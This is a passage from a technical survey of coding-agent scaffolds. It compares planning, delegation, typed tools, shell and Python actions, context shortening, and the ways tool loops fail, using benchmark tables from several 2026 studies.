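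The main agent can hand part of the work to subagents, which are separate model runs. The general subagents followed the usual stages of software development, from analysing requirements to repairing defects. The task-specific ones studied the original program's behaviour, compared it with the new program's, and reviewed the submission. Both types greatly increased the number of tool calls, but only the task-specific ones raised the score. Delegation therefore seems to help when the task needs the delegated work.

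Context compression cut input tokens by more than half but lowered the score by about five points with Qwen and four with DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to discarded requirements and debugging details, which an agent writing a large program may need again much later.

Agents using the plain scaffold tended to fail in two opposite ways. Some tested the original program repeatedly without covering its main functions, while others tried it a few times and assumed they understood it. On a task to rebuild `jq`, a command-line tool for processing JSON, mini-SWE-agent ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, the agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%. On `calcurse`, a calendar program, the number of runs rose from 3 to 45 and the share of tests passed from 62% to 75%.

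The full NanoHarness scored 50.25 with Qwen and 51.35 with DeepSeek, within about two points of Claude Code and OpenCode. It included context compression and general subagents, which had each lowered the score when added alone. A version without them might score higher, but Hu and colleagues only added components singly or all at once and did not remove them one at a time from the full system. The study therefore also doesn't show how much planning contributes once the other components are in place.

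### The author of the plan matters

In both component studies, the model that did the work also wrote the plan. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) varied who wrote the plan. Its scaffold lets the agent investigate freely but blocks its first attempt to edit the source code. A separate planner then reads the task and the agent's history so far, and writes the likely cause of the bug, the code to change and the intended repair. The agent continues with this plan in its history.

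To isolate the effect of the plan, the researchers restored failed SWE-bench Verified runs to a point just before the first edit and let each continue with its remaining budget. The table shows how many then succeeded.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-Coder-30B, 223 failed runs | Devstral-Small, 174 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 (4.0%) | 14 (8.0%) |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 13 (5.8%) | 17 (9.8%) |
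| A plan from its own model | 12 (5.4%) | 20 (11.5%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 22 (9.9%) | 12 (6.9%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (13.9%) | 29 (16.7%) |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35.4%) | 53 (30.5%) |

A plan from the agent's own model was little better than letting the run continue, while a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol fixed about a third of the failures. In live runs, Sol's plans raised Qwen3-Coder's pass rate in OpenHands from 45.4% to 62.2%, and the planning cost about four cents per task. Much of this gain probably comes from having a stronger model diagnose the bug rather than from writing a plan.

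Poor plans can do damage. Patel and colleagues also restarted 178 successful runs from the same point. With no plan, 10 failed. With plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 also failed, and with plans from a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, 26 failed.

A human can also write the plan. SWE-agent's standard prompt tells the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch, but the scaffold does not enforce this order as a fixed pipeline would. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of the prompt with four models on 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Removing the plan lowered every model's pass rate. The drop was large for DeepSeek-R1 but small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-Small, because they mostly followed the same steps without being told to.

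An incomplete plan was generally worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it submitted patches it would otherwise have tested and corrected. DeepSeek-R1's losses are harder to interpret. When the plan left out reproduction, it produced malformed tool calls on 349 tasks, which caused much of the decline.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved the pass rate of all four models. But three reruns with the unchanged standard plan also differed significantly from one another, so small gains in this study may reflect variation between runs. GPT-5 mini solved 34 tasks without the plan that it had failed with the plan, but only 4 of these differences remained consistent after the reruns.

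Some developers now commit plan files to their repositories. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) describes what these files contain and calls their effect on outcomes the most pressing open question.

### Why did planning do so little in CodeAgent?

With the stronger models, CodeAgent's planning strategy did only slightly better than direct generation and much worse than the fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues ran no experiment to find out why, so the explanations below are conjectures, though later results make some of them more plausible.

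The model may have planned too early, since it wrote its list before opening any file. Patel and colleagues took the same failed runs and compared planning after 20% of the recorded actions with planning just before the first edit. Of 207 tasks, 26 were rescued only by the later plan and 15 only by the earlier one. This favors later planning, as expected, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.12). CodeAgent's plan came even earlier, so its timing may have hurt more.

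Another possibility is that the plan could not change. The to-do lists of 2026 let the model add an item when it discovers something, whereas CodeAgent's description includes no such step. But neither component study compares a revisable list with a fixed one. The gain from repeating SWE-agent's standard plan suggests that some of a to-do list's benefit may come from repetition, even if nothing on the list changes.

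The planner may also have been too weak. CodeAgent's models wrote their own plans, and a plan from the agent's own model hardly helped in the experiment with failed runs. But a weak planner cannot be the full explanation, because the same models did much better under the fixed rules.

The most likely explanation is that the planning strategy led to fewer searches of the repository. Zhang and colleagues write that the model chooses a tool only for complex subtasks, so it might never look for existing code that does something simple, such as the sampler in the `RandomForest` task. Most of GPT-3.5's gain under ReAct probably came from reading the repository's code, so a strategy that rarely read it would lose most of that gain. Counting the searches in the planning runs would test this, but the published counts cover only ReAct.

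## Does it matter whether the model calls typed functions or writes shell commands?

Whether it matters depends on the model. A model that handles the shell well can do without typed functions, often at a lower cost. One that doesn't can lose a third or more of its pass rate without them. Most of that loss seems to come from runs in which the model never edits a file, rather than from worse code.

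### Four ways to write the same action

Suppose the new `RandomForest` class creates its trees with `depth=5`, but the argument is named `max_depth` in the `DecisionTree` constructor. The model can write the correction in four formats.

| Format | The action |
|---|---|
| Parsed text | `Action: Replace(rf.py, depth=5, max_depth=5)` |
| Typed function call | `{"name": "edit_file", "arguments": {"path": "rf.py", "old_text": "depth=5", "new_text": "max_depth=5"}}` |
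| Shell command | `sed -i 's/depth=5/max_depth=5/' rf.py` |
| Python | `p = Path("rf.py"); p.write_text(p.read_text().replace("depth=5", "max_depth=5"))` |

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the Python format CodeAct in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. Each action is a short program.

In practice, models often write shell commands inside typed function calls. The bash-only interface that Fan and colleagues tested is a typed function that takes the shell command as a string argument. They therefore compared one general function with several specialised ones.

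A specialised function can include checks. In the same scaffold, `edit_file` will not change a file that the model has not read in full. It also returns an error if the old text occurs more than once, unless the call specifies replacing every occurrence. After an edit to a Python file, the scaffold checks for syntax errors and undefined names. The `sed` command has none of these safeguards. If `rf.py` also contained `min_depth=5` on another line, `sed` would turn it into `min_max_depth=5` without a warning, and so would the Python version.

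### How each format fails

Parsed text fails when the model's reply doesn't match the expected pattern. A typed call can name a tool that doesn't exist, leave out an argument or point to a missing file. A shell command must also follow the shell's quoting rules. In `grep 'can't open' log.txt`, for example, the apostrophe ends the quoted search phrase after `can`, and the command fails.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) counted such errors in runs on real GitHub issues. The models had either the shell alone or the shell plus typed tools for searching, viewing, editing and creating files. The table shows the average number of errors per run for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models tested.

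| Type of error | Shell alone | With typed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed command | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Edit that breaks the program | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| Wrong target, such as a missing file | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Typed tools almost eliminated malformed commands and prevented most broken edits. Errors with the wrong target became more common, perhaps because typed tools report mistakes that the shell doesn't. The two stronger models had less to gain, since with the shell alone Kimi K2.5 averaged only 0.35 errors per run and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.54.

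Nesting adds another source of errors because each layer has its own rules for special characters. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary JSON function calls with Python scripts that the model had to pass to a shell, using 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. Although the prompt told them to use real line breaks, three of the 14 models wrote the two characters `\n` instead, so their longer scripts failed with a syntax error. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% with JSON to 55.0% with Python, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%.

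This test overstates how much the error would matter in a coding agent. The run ended after one script, so the model couldn't read the error message and try again. In an agent loop, the same mistake might waste only one step, unless the model kept repeating it.

A model using JSON calls can miss some when it has to make many at once. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call in tasks with up to 70 parallel calls, but never did in tasks with 100. It made all 100 when it wrote Python, because a loop can make any number of calls. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 in either format. Coding agents rarely need so many calls in one step, so this limit should seldom matter.

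Any format can return too much output. In one run on a Django task, a broad keyword search by OpenAI's agent Codex CLI matched unrelated data and filled the output limit of about 40,000 characters. Specialised functions can set lower limits by default. In Fan and colleagues' scaffold, the text search returns at most 100 matches and the file reader at most 2,000 lines unless the model requests more. In a shell, the model has to limit the output itself, for instance by adding `| head -100`.

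### From SWE-agent's commands back to the shell

In 2024, the developers of SWE-agent argued that coding models need a specially designed "agent-computer interface". *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that SWE-agent's own commands outperformed a plain shell by 10.7 points on SWE-bench. A gain of that size is plausible if the models of the time made as many shell and editing errors as Qwen3-Coder-30B.

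The same group later built mini-SWE-agent, a shell-only agent of about 100 lines, to find out whether an agent "100x simpler" could work nearly as well (*Mini SWE Agent*, PyPI). Lieret and Jimenez (2026) report in *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* that Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it. Specialised commands are therefore not necessary for a high score, but they might still have raised this one. Finding out would take a matching run with typed tools.

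### Typed tools against the shell alone

Fan and colleagues compared a full tool set with a bash-only condition. The full set has the shell, a planning tool, and functions for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and for fetching web pages. The bash-only condition kept only the shell and the planning tool. The runs with the full set also served as the "plan" condition in their planning experiment.

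The table gives pass rates, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, full set | SWE-bench Verified, bash-only | Terminal-Bench 2.1, full set | Terminal-Bench 2.1, bash-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
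| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the differences for the 30B, 550B and Mistral models are statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench, only the 30B model's difference is significant. Mistral did much worse with the shell alone on SWE-bench Verified and somewhat better with it on Terminal-Bench, but the Terminal-Bench difference is six tasks out of 89 and could be chance.

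When only the shell was available, the 30B model often called tools that it had learned in training but that the scaffold did not provide. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its bash-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run fell from 71 steps to 15. The model failed to adapt to the available tools, but this may be weak evidence of how well it can write shell commands. A scaffold that responded to an unknown tool name with a list of the available tools might recover some of these runs, though Fan and colleagues did not test this.

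Mistral's loss on SWE-bench Verified also began early in the run. It made no edit in 32.8% of its runs without the typed tools, compared with 1.2% when it had them. Among its failed runs, the share that never found the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%.

Terminal-Bench relies more on the command line. With the full set of tools, Mistral already used the shell for 71.9% of its actions there, compared with 40.4% on SWE-bench Verified, so it lost less when the other tools were removed. This could explain why having only the shell did no harm on Terminal-Bench, even if the six-task gain is noise.

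For the 550B model, the bash-only interface raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3.6 points and cut the cost by more than half. The model made 32% fewer tool calls and wrote more code at a time, with the median size of a run's largest edit rising from 18 lines to 54. It also returned less often to files it had already edited.

Removing `edit_file` also removed its checks on edits, and the two conditions had different instructions. The results therefore apply only to the two interfaces as a whole, and it is not clear which part helped the 30B model or held back the 550B model. NanoHarness scored higher with added file tools on both of its large models, so a strong model does not always do better with the shell alone.

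### Typed tools make success more repeatable

Xu and colleagues tried to keep the models' abilities the same and change only the interface. Their three models attempted each of 65 SWE-bench Live tasks ten times with each of six interfaces, for a total of 11,700 runs. The average pass rate was broadly similar across the interfaces, but success was more repeatable with typed tools.

To measure this, they used pass^k, the chance that $k$ attempts at the same task all succeed. If $c$ of $n$ attempts passed, it is

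$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over tasks. A task solved in eight attempts out of ten has a pass rate of 0.80, but its pass^5 is only 56/252, or 0.22. The measure gives most weight to tasks that the model solves almost every time.

| Model | pass^5, shell alone | pass^5, typed tools added | pass^5, Python alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.046 | 0.106 | 0.016 |
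| Kimi K2.5 | 0.290 | 0.304 | 0.265 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.283 |

Typed tools more than doubled Qwen's score, probably in part because it made fewer broken edits. The other two models each gained less than two points. The gains for Qwen and Kimi were about the same with 30 attempts per task as with ten, but the 65 tasks are still a small sample. In a further test on 72 tasks, which included new features and debugging, typed tools raised pass^5 for Qwen in all three categories and for Kimi in two.

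The effect on cost differed by model. With typed tools, Qwen took 33% fewer steps, while Kimi took 5% more and Sonnet 8% more. Kimi and Sonnet tended to combine several operations in one shell command, such as finding a file and printing part of it. With typed tools, they had to make separate calls for these operations, which raised both models' input tokens by about 20%. Nemotron-3 550B was cheaper to run with the shell alone, probably for the same reason.

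A typed tool can also perform a more complex task than a shell command. One of the interfaces added a search tool that passes a plain-language question to a second copy of the model, which searches the repository with shell commands. With this tool, the agents read 5 to 6 percentage points more of the relevant files, but also more irrelevant ones, and their final patches were not consistently more varied. Tools for writing notes or recording hypotheses had little effect. The models mostly used the notes to repeat reasoning they would have written anyway.

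### Python saves steps

Wang and colleagues made the original case for having models act by writing code. They tested 17 models on 82 tasks that each needed several tools, in areas such as travel planning and finance. Python had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the models. GPT-4 Turbo solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with parsed text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer steps per task with Python. However, Claude Instant did better with JSON, solving 31.7% of the tasks compared with 20.7% with Python.

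In the same experiment, JSON did better than text with seven of the nine proprietary models, though never by more than nine tasks. Wang and colleagues asked for each format in the prompt, so the result compares notations and does not test the function-calling interface that providers now train their models to use. None of the tasks involved editing a repository.

Results are similar for recent models, apart from the faulty line breaks. In the test by Patel and colleagues, 11 of the 14 models did at least as well with Python as with JSON. The averages across all 14 were 77.0% for Python and 78.6% for JSON, but without the three models that made the line-break error, they were 82.3% and 78.0%. This benchmark also has no repository, and its functions only return their own arguments, so it measures how accurately a model writes calls, not how well it uses the results.

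On repository tasks, Xu and colleagues found that Python mainly saved steps. Compared with the shell alone, it cut the average run from 77 steps to 46 for Qwen, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 80 to 55 for Sonnet. Python gave the models no new abilities. In a sample of 100 Python actions, 97 did things the models could also do from the shell, and the other three were too broken to interpret.

Fewer steps save money even if the model reads and writes the same amount of text, because each step sends the whole history to the model again. Suppose the task description has $Q$ tokens, and actions and results add $H$ tokens in total, spread evenly over $T$ steps. The total input is then

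$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Q + (t-1)\frac{H}{T}\right) = TQ + \frac{H(T-1)}{2}$$

which grows almost in proportion to $T$. With Qwen's averages, $H$ was about 30,800 tokens with the shell and 28,800 with Python, nearly the same. But the second term falls from about 1.17 million tokens to 0.65 million. The saving in money is usually smaller, since providers charge less for input they have recently processed and stored.

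Sonnet was also more efficient with Python because it tended to edit and run the code in a single action, which showed sooner whether a change worked. With the shell alone, it often rewrote the same file several times before running it.

These savings may not be worthwhile with a weak model. Qwen's pass^5 fell from 0.046 to 0.016 with Python. The drop is equivalent to consistently solving only about two fewer tasks, but Qwen's score was already low.

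### Restricting Claude Code and Codex

Yang and colleagues tested whether these results carry over to commercial coding agents. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, each with three sets of tools:

- the agent's default tools
- the shell and read-only tools for browsing files, without the editing tools
- a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell code in a session that keeps its variables between calls

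The agents attempted 100 repository tasks from SWE-bench and 93 computation tasks, such as data processing, that Yang and colleagues wrote. Each agent ran three times per task with each tool set. The table compares `execute_code` with whichever of the other two tool sets was cheaper on average.

| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate, in points | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 | −24.6% |
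| Computation | Codex CLI | +2.5 | −6.7% |
| SWE-bench | Claude Code | −1.7 | +14.4% |
| SWE-bench | Codex CLI | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the changes in pass rate is significant. On SWE-bench, 74% of the tasks for Claude Code and 79% for Codex had the same outcome in all nine runs, so the tools could have affected only about a quarter of the tasks. A real difference of a few points could still have gone unnoticed.

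The savings of 24.6% and 19.9% are significant, while the other two changes in cost are not. Codex's saving came from shorter input rather than fewer steps, since it made about 18 model calls per SWE-bench task with either its default tools or `execute_code`. Its scripts did several lookups at once and printed only what it needed, which greatly reduced the number of very long outputs.

Claude Code wrote 40% more output on SWE-bench with `execute_code`, partly because it had to write a script for every edit instead of calling its editing tool. Much of the extra cost came from long runs on tasks it failed anyway. On tasks it usually solved with all three sets, the cost differed by only 4.1%, which is also not significant.

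Removing the editing tools did not always reduce cost. On SWE-bench, Codex cost 4.8% more with the shell and read-only tools than with its default tools. Codex has no setting to disable its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues forbade its use in the prompt. This restriction was less strict than the one on Claude Code, though fewer than 1% of Codex's calls went to the forbidden tool.

### Does a strict format make the code worse?

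A model that edits a file through a typed function has to write its code as a JSON string, with line breaks and quotation marks escaped. This might interfere with its programming. The most direct test would be to give the same model the same programming task twice, changing only whether it writes the code as plain text or inside a typed call.

The results from Fan and colleagues offer a rougher test. Both their interfaces put code inside a JSON string, but `edit_file` also makes the model quote the old text exactly, while the shell lets it choose how to make the change. If the stricter format made the code worse, runs that reached an edit should have succeeded less often with the full tool set. The table shows the success rates of these runs on SWE-bench Verified, calculated from their counts of runs with and without an edit.

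| Model | Runs with an edit, full set | Runs with an edit, bash-only | Of these, passed with full set | Of these, passed with bash-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 72% | 25% | 35% | about 40% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 76% | 76% | 58% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 98% | 98% | 67% | 71% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 99% | 67% | 69% | 67% |

Runs that made an edit succeeded at similar rates with either interface. Mistral's pass rate fell by 23 points without the typed tools, but almost all of the loss came from runs that made no edits. Among runs that made an edit, the 30B model even did slightly better with the shell, though those few runs probably included more of the easy tasks. The typed tools' built-in checks may also have hidden a small loss of quality by catching errors early.

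## When does a tool loop lower the pass rate?

A tool loop lowers the pass rate when the model could have solved the task in one reply, but the loop ends without a working solution. The run may reach its step limit, fill the context window, stop before any edit, repeat an action that keeps failing, or submit an empty or invalid patch. Most of these failures are simple to fix, so a low score in a loop can be due more to the settings than to the model.

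### Writing a method with and without the loop

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tests how well models write methods that were removed from the Django repository. The test set has 359 methods with a median length of four lines. Each model receives a description of the missing method, and its answer must pass the Django tests that fail without that method.

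Under direct generation, the prompt also contained the rest of the source file. In the SWE-agent scaffold, the model received only the file's path and had ten steps to read the file and write the method. Two of the four models were ordinary versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The other two, called SWE-agent-LM, were the same models after further training on trajectories of agents fixing software issues.

| Model | Direct generation | SWE-agent, ten steps |
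|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 52.92% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM 7B | 5.85% | 24.51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 64.07% | 8.59% |
| SWE-agent-LM 32B | 66.57% | 39.62% |

The loop lowered the pass rates of three of the four models by 27 to 55 points. Even the 32B model trained for agent work did much better without it.

The 7B version of SWE-agent-LM is an exception only because its direct replies scored so poorly. On 113 methods that the original 7B model had got right, it wrapped its code in agent-style markup that the test software could not run. It scored 24.51% in the loop, which is still less than half of what the original model scored in one reply.

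The comparison favours direct generation, because only that condition put the file in the prompt. The CodeAgent comparison was biased the other way, because its baseline was not given the repository's code. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the loop, which would require giving both conditions the same file. But developers often know which file a new method belongs in, and these results suggest putting that file in the prompt instead of making the model look for it.

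### Running out of steps

Reading the file, writing the method and submitting it take at least three steps, so a limit of ten leaves little room for searching or repairing a bad edit. When SWE-agent-LM 32B had 75 steps, its pass rate rose from 39.62% to 63.51%. Shibaev and colleagues infer that running out of steps was the main cause of failure at the ten-step limit. They did not run the other models with 75 steps, so it is unclear how much of the ordinary Qwen models' much larger losses came from running out of steps.

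The model passed 63.51% of the methods, 11 fewer than in a single reply. This difference would not be significant if the results differed between the two conditions on 27 or more of the 359 methods, which seems likely. The higher limit therefore removed most or all of the harm, but the loop still used extra model calls without any benefit.

A time limit can have the same effect. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from CodeAgent's, ran several models in four scaffolds. One benchmark, LOCA-Bench, tests long plans in which the model uses tools to bring an application into an exact state. With Kimi K2.7, 120 of 300 runs timed out in OpenCode and none in Codex CLI. The pass rate was 27.7% in OpenCode and 54.0% in Codex CLI. LOCA-Bench does not test programming, and the scaffolds differ in more than speed, but with 40% of its runs timing out, OpenCode had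 little chance of a high score.

### Filling the context window

If the scaffold never shortens the history, a long run eventually exceeds the context window and ends with an error. Fan and colleagues measured this effect by running their scaffold at four window sizes, with and without shortening the history. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, and the third column gives the range across four methods of shortening.

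| Context window, in tokens | Nemotron-3 550B, full history | Nemotron-3 550B, shortened history | Average gain from shortening, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6.4% | 51.4–58.4% | 35.7 points |
| 64,000 | 29.4% | 63.4–65.8% | 15.9 points |
| 96,000 | 51.0% | 65.0–67.2% | 5.5 points |
| 128,000 | 59.8% | 65.2–67.4% | 2.7 points |

The gain shrinks as the window grows because fewer runs overflow. With the full history, overflow ended 78.7% of runs on average in the smallest window and 8.7% in the largest. It ended no runs with a shortened history. On Terminal-Bench, the average gain fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

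With the full history in the smallest window, the 550B model scored below the 30B model, which solved 9.4%. The larger model tends to take more steps, with a median of 70 per run in the 128,000-token window, compared with 39 for the 30B model. A stronger model that takes more steps can therefore lose more from a small window than a weaker one that stops early.

The two basic remedies are elision and summarization. Elision replaces an old tool result with a short note of its length. If the model read all of `dt.py` early in the `RandomForest` task, the scaffold would replace that text with a note giving the number of lines removed and telling the model it could read the file again. Elision needs no extra model call, but the model loses any detail in the removed text until it retrieves it.

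Summarization sends the oldest part of the history to a model in a separate call. In the scaffold that Fan and colleagues built, the same model writes the summary under fixed headings, including the goal, the files touched, the errors and the next step. A summary could preserve that the `DecisionTree` constructor takes `max_depth`, which elision would remove. But it requires an extra model call and can leave out something that later proves important.

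Their combined method omits old results when the history reaches 60% of the usable window, and summarises the oldest steps if the history still exceeds 85%. It always keeps the task description and the most recent steps in full. It had pass rates similar to the other methods and the lowest average cost in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

Elision alone did worse than summarization when the context window was very small. With a 32,000-token window, the 550B model solved 51.4% of SWE-bench Verified at $2.57 per task with elision, and 58.4% at $1.25 with summarization. Elision leaves the model's own messages in the history, and runs that relied on it still nearly filled the smallest window.

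Fan and colleagues also tried storing the elided text and giving the model a tool to retrieve it. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered this tool, no model called it. The pass rate averaged 0.36 points lower with the tool than with elision alone.

Shortening the history is risky when the context window has room for all of it, and doing so lowered scores in the NanoHarness experiment on writing whole programs. Fan and colleagues found no such loss on average, perhaps because their scaffold shortens the history only when the window is fairly full and because fixing an issue requires fewer details than writing a program.

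### A test with a very small window

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis tested a similar remedy on models that can run locally. Both versions of the scaffold used the same model, tools and tasks. One kept the full history and stopped when the context window was full. The other shortened old tool results, responded when the model seemed stuck, and corrected or blocked a few predictable bad commands.

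The scaffold starts shortening tool results when the input reaches half the window. It keeps the four newest results complete and only the beginning and end of each older one. The maximum length halves each time a result's age doubles. In one Django run, the scaffold cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. It doesn't call a model to do this, so the same history always produces the same shortened version.

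The main model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with a limit of 480 seconds per attempt on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Pro runs used an earlier version of the modified scaffold.

| Benchmark | Window, in tokens | Solved with full history | Solved with modified scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 169 tasks | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
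| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 316 tasks | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |

With the 20,480-token window, 34 tasks were solved only with the modified scaffold and 5 only with the full history, a difference far too large to be due to chance. On SWE-bench Pro, the split was 47 to 6. The gain disappears on both benchmarks when the window is large enough to hold the full history.

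The full-history version solved 59 fewer tasks with the smallest window than with the largest, and the modified scaffold recovered 29 of them. The share recovered is only a rough estimate, because Lewis tested the window sizes one after another with slightly different software.

Many of the losses came from runs that filled the window before making an edit. Lewis used an earlier run with a large window to estimate how much reading each task needs. On SWE-bench Verified, half of the full-history runs are expected to fail this way when a task needs reading equal to 71% of the small window. The modified scaffold reached the same failure rate at about 2.5 times as much reading.

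The same modifications helped three other models in the smallest window without retuning. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 from 16 to 25, though Nemotron-Cascade 2's gain could be chance (p = 0.06).

The experiment measures the combined effect of all the changes. Shortening probably mattered most, since it took effect in 140 of the 169 runs with the smallest window, while the detector for stuck runs found a problem in only 31. The modified scaffold solved more tasks because its runs continued after the others had stopped, which also meant it used about twice as many steps and input tokens. That is useful, but it is not a gain in efficiency. Each version ran only once on each task.

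### Stopping before any edit

A run can also end early with plenty of steps and space left, as many of Nemotron-3 30B's runs did when it had no planning tool or only a shell. Some scaffolds treat a response without a tool call as the end of the task. In these, a run also ends by accident if the model announces an action but omits the call, or if its response is cut off before the call.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such missing actions in Kimi K2.7's runs on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days. They counted responses in which the reasoning contained a plan for the next step but the response had no tool call or visible text. These occurred in 40.5% of runs with the scaffold Pi, 6.75% with Codex CLI, and none with OpenCode or DeepAgents. All but one of these responses were the last in their run.

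The scores were about 12 out of 100 in Pi and Codex CLI, compared with 59 in DeepAgents and 70 in OpenCode. Within Pi and Codex CLI, runs with a missing action scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so something other than missing actions must account for most of the gap.

Almost every run in these two low-scoring pairings ended normally and produced a result the benchmark could grade, so the problem would not have appeared in an error log.

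### Repeating a failing action

A model that repeats a failed command uses up its steps and adds another copy of the same error to its history. A scaffold can detect this repetition without understanding the task. Fan and colleagues' scaffold counts consecutive calls to the same tool with identical arguments. After five, it prompts the model to try something else. After eight, it ends the run if the calls are failing.

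This rule misses a model that alternates between two failing commands or changes one irrelevant character each time. Lewis's detector also looks for the same error recurring and for repeated reading without an edit. On SWE-bench Pro, it found at least one such pattern in 153 of 314 runs. But a broader rule is more likely to interrupt useful work, such as rerunning a test after changing the code.

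We do not know how much these detectors raise the pass rate, because Fan and colleagues left theirs on in every condition and Lewis tested the detector only as part of the whole package. A model may also repeat itself because it cannot fix the bug, in which case it would have failed even without the repetition.

The possible cost savings are clearer. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in Pi on 45 SWE-bench tasks, the most expensive nine of the 180 runs (5%) used about 83% of all the tokens. Failed runs used nearly all of the total. Not all of this was repetition, but stopping a few runaway attempts would have saved most of the money.

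### Submitting an empty or invalid patch

The loop can still fail at the last step, when it submits a patch. *When Agents Fail* distinguishes solving a task from ending validly. On SWE-bench, a run ends validly if it stops normally and submits a non-empty patch that can be applied to the repository, even if the patch is incorrect.

The study used the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had estimated would take an experienced developer at least an hour. Each model attempted every task four times in each scaffold. Each cell shows the pass rate, then the share of runs that ended validly, both in per cent.

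| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 / 99.4 | 32.2 / 99.4 | 35.6 / 94.4 | 36.1 / 99.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 / 47.8 | 62.8 / 95.0 | 52.2 / 87.2 | 30.6 / 70.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 / 25.6 | 48.9 / 95.0 | 42.2 / 96.1 | 10.6 / 39.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 / 80.6 | 22.2 / 88.9 | 25.0 / 92.2 | 26.7 / 98.3 |

A tool loop can greatly lower a model's pass rate. Kimi K2.7 solved 10.6% of the tasks in Codex CLI, where more than 60% of its runs did not end validly, and 48.9% in OpenCode, where 95% ended validly.

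Invalid endings explain only part of this gap. In Codex CLI, 71 of Kimi's 180 runs ended validly and 19 solved the task, so at most 27% of the valid runs succeeded. In OpenCode, 171 runs ended validly and 88 solved the task, so at least 46% of the valid runs succeeded, even if all nine invalid runs did too. If every Codex CLI run had ended validly and succeeded at the same rate as the valid ones, the pass rate would have been at most 27%, still far below OpenCode's.

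A valid ending also does not show that the fix is correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview ended validly in at least 94% of its runs in every scaffold, but solved at most 36.1% of the tasks in any of them. A newer and larger DeepSeek model in its own scaffold ended validly in all 180 runs, but 53 of those runs did not solve the task.

A run can also solve the task but end abnormally, as 25 did across the 16 pairings in the table. Ten of these were among MiniMax M3's 56 successes in DeepAgents. A scaffold that discards the edited files after a crash or timeout would lose such solutions. SWE-agent reduces this risk by submitting the current state of the files when the run reaches its step limit, as it did in the Django experiment.

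### Telling the failures apart in a trajectory

A developer can start by checking how the run ended and whether it left a usable patch. The table lists the signs of each failure and a remedy to test.

| What the trajectory shows | Likely failure | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| New searches, edits or tests right up to the limit | Too few steps or too little time | A higher limit on the same tasks |
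| Input grows to the size of the window, then an overflow error | Full context window | Eliding old tool results, then summarising if necessary |
| A normal ending well below the limits, with no edit | Early stop | A reminder to continue, and a list of valid tools after an unknown call |
| The same call and the same error several times | Repeated failing action | A reminder to read the error and try a different action |
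| Edited files, but an empty or rejected patch | Failed submission | Automatic submission, with a check that the patch applies |
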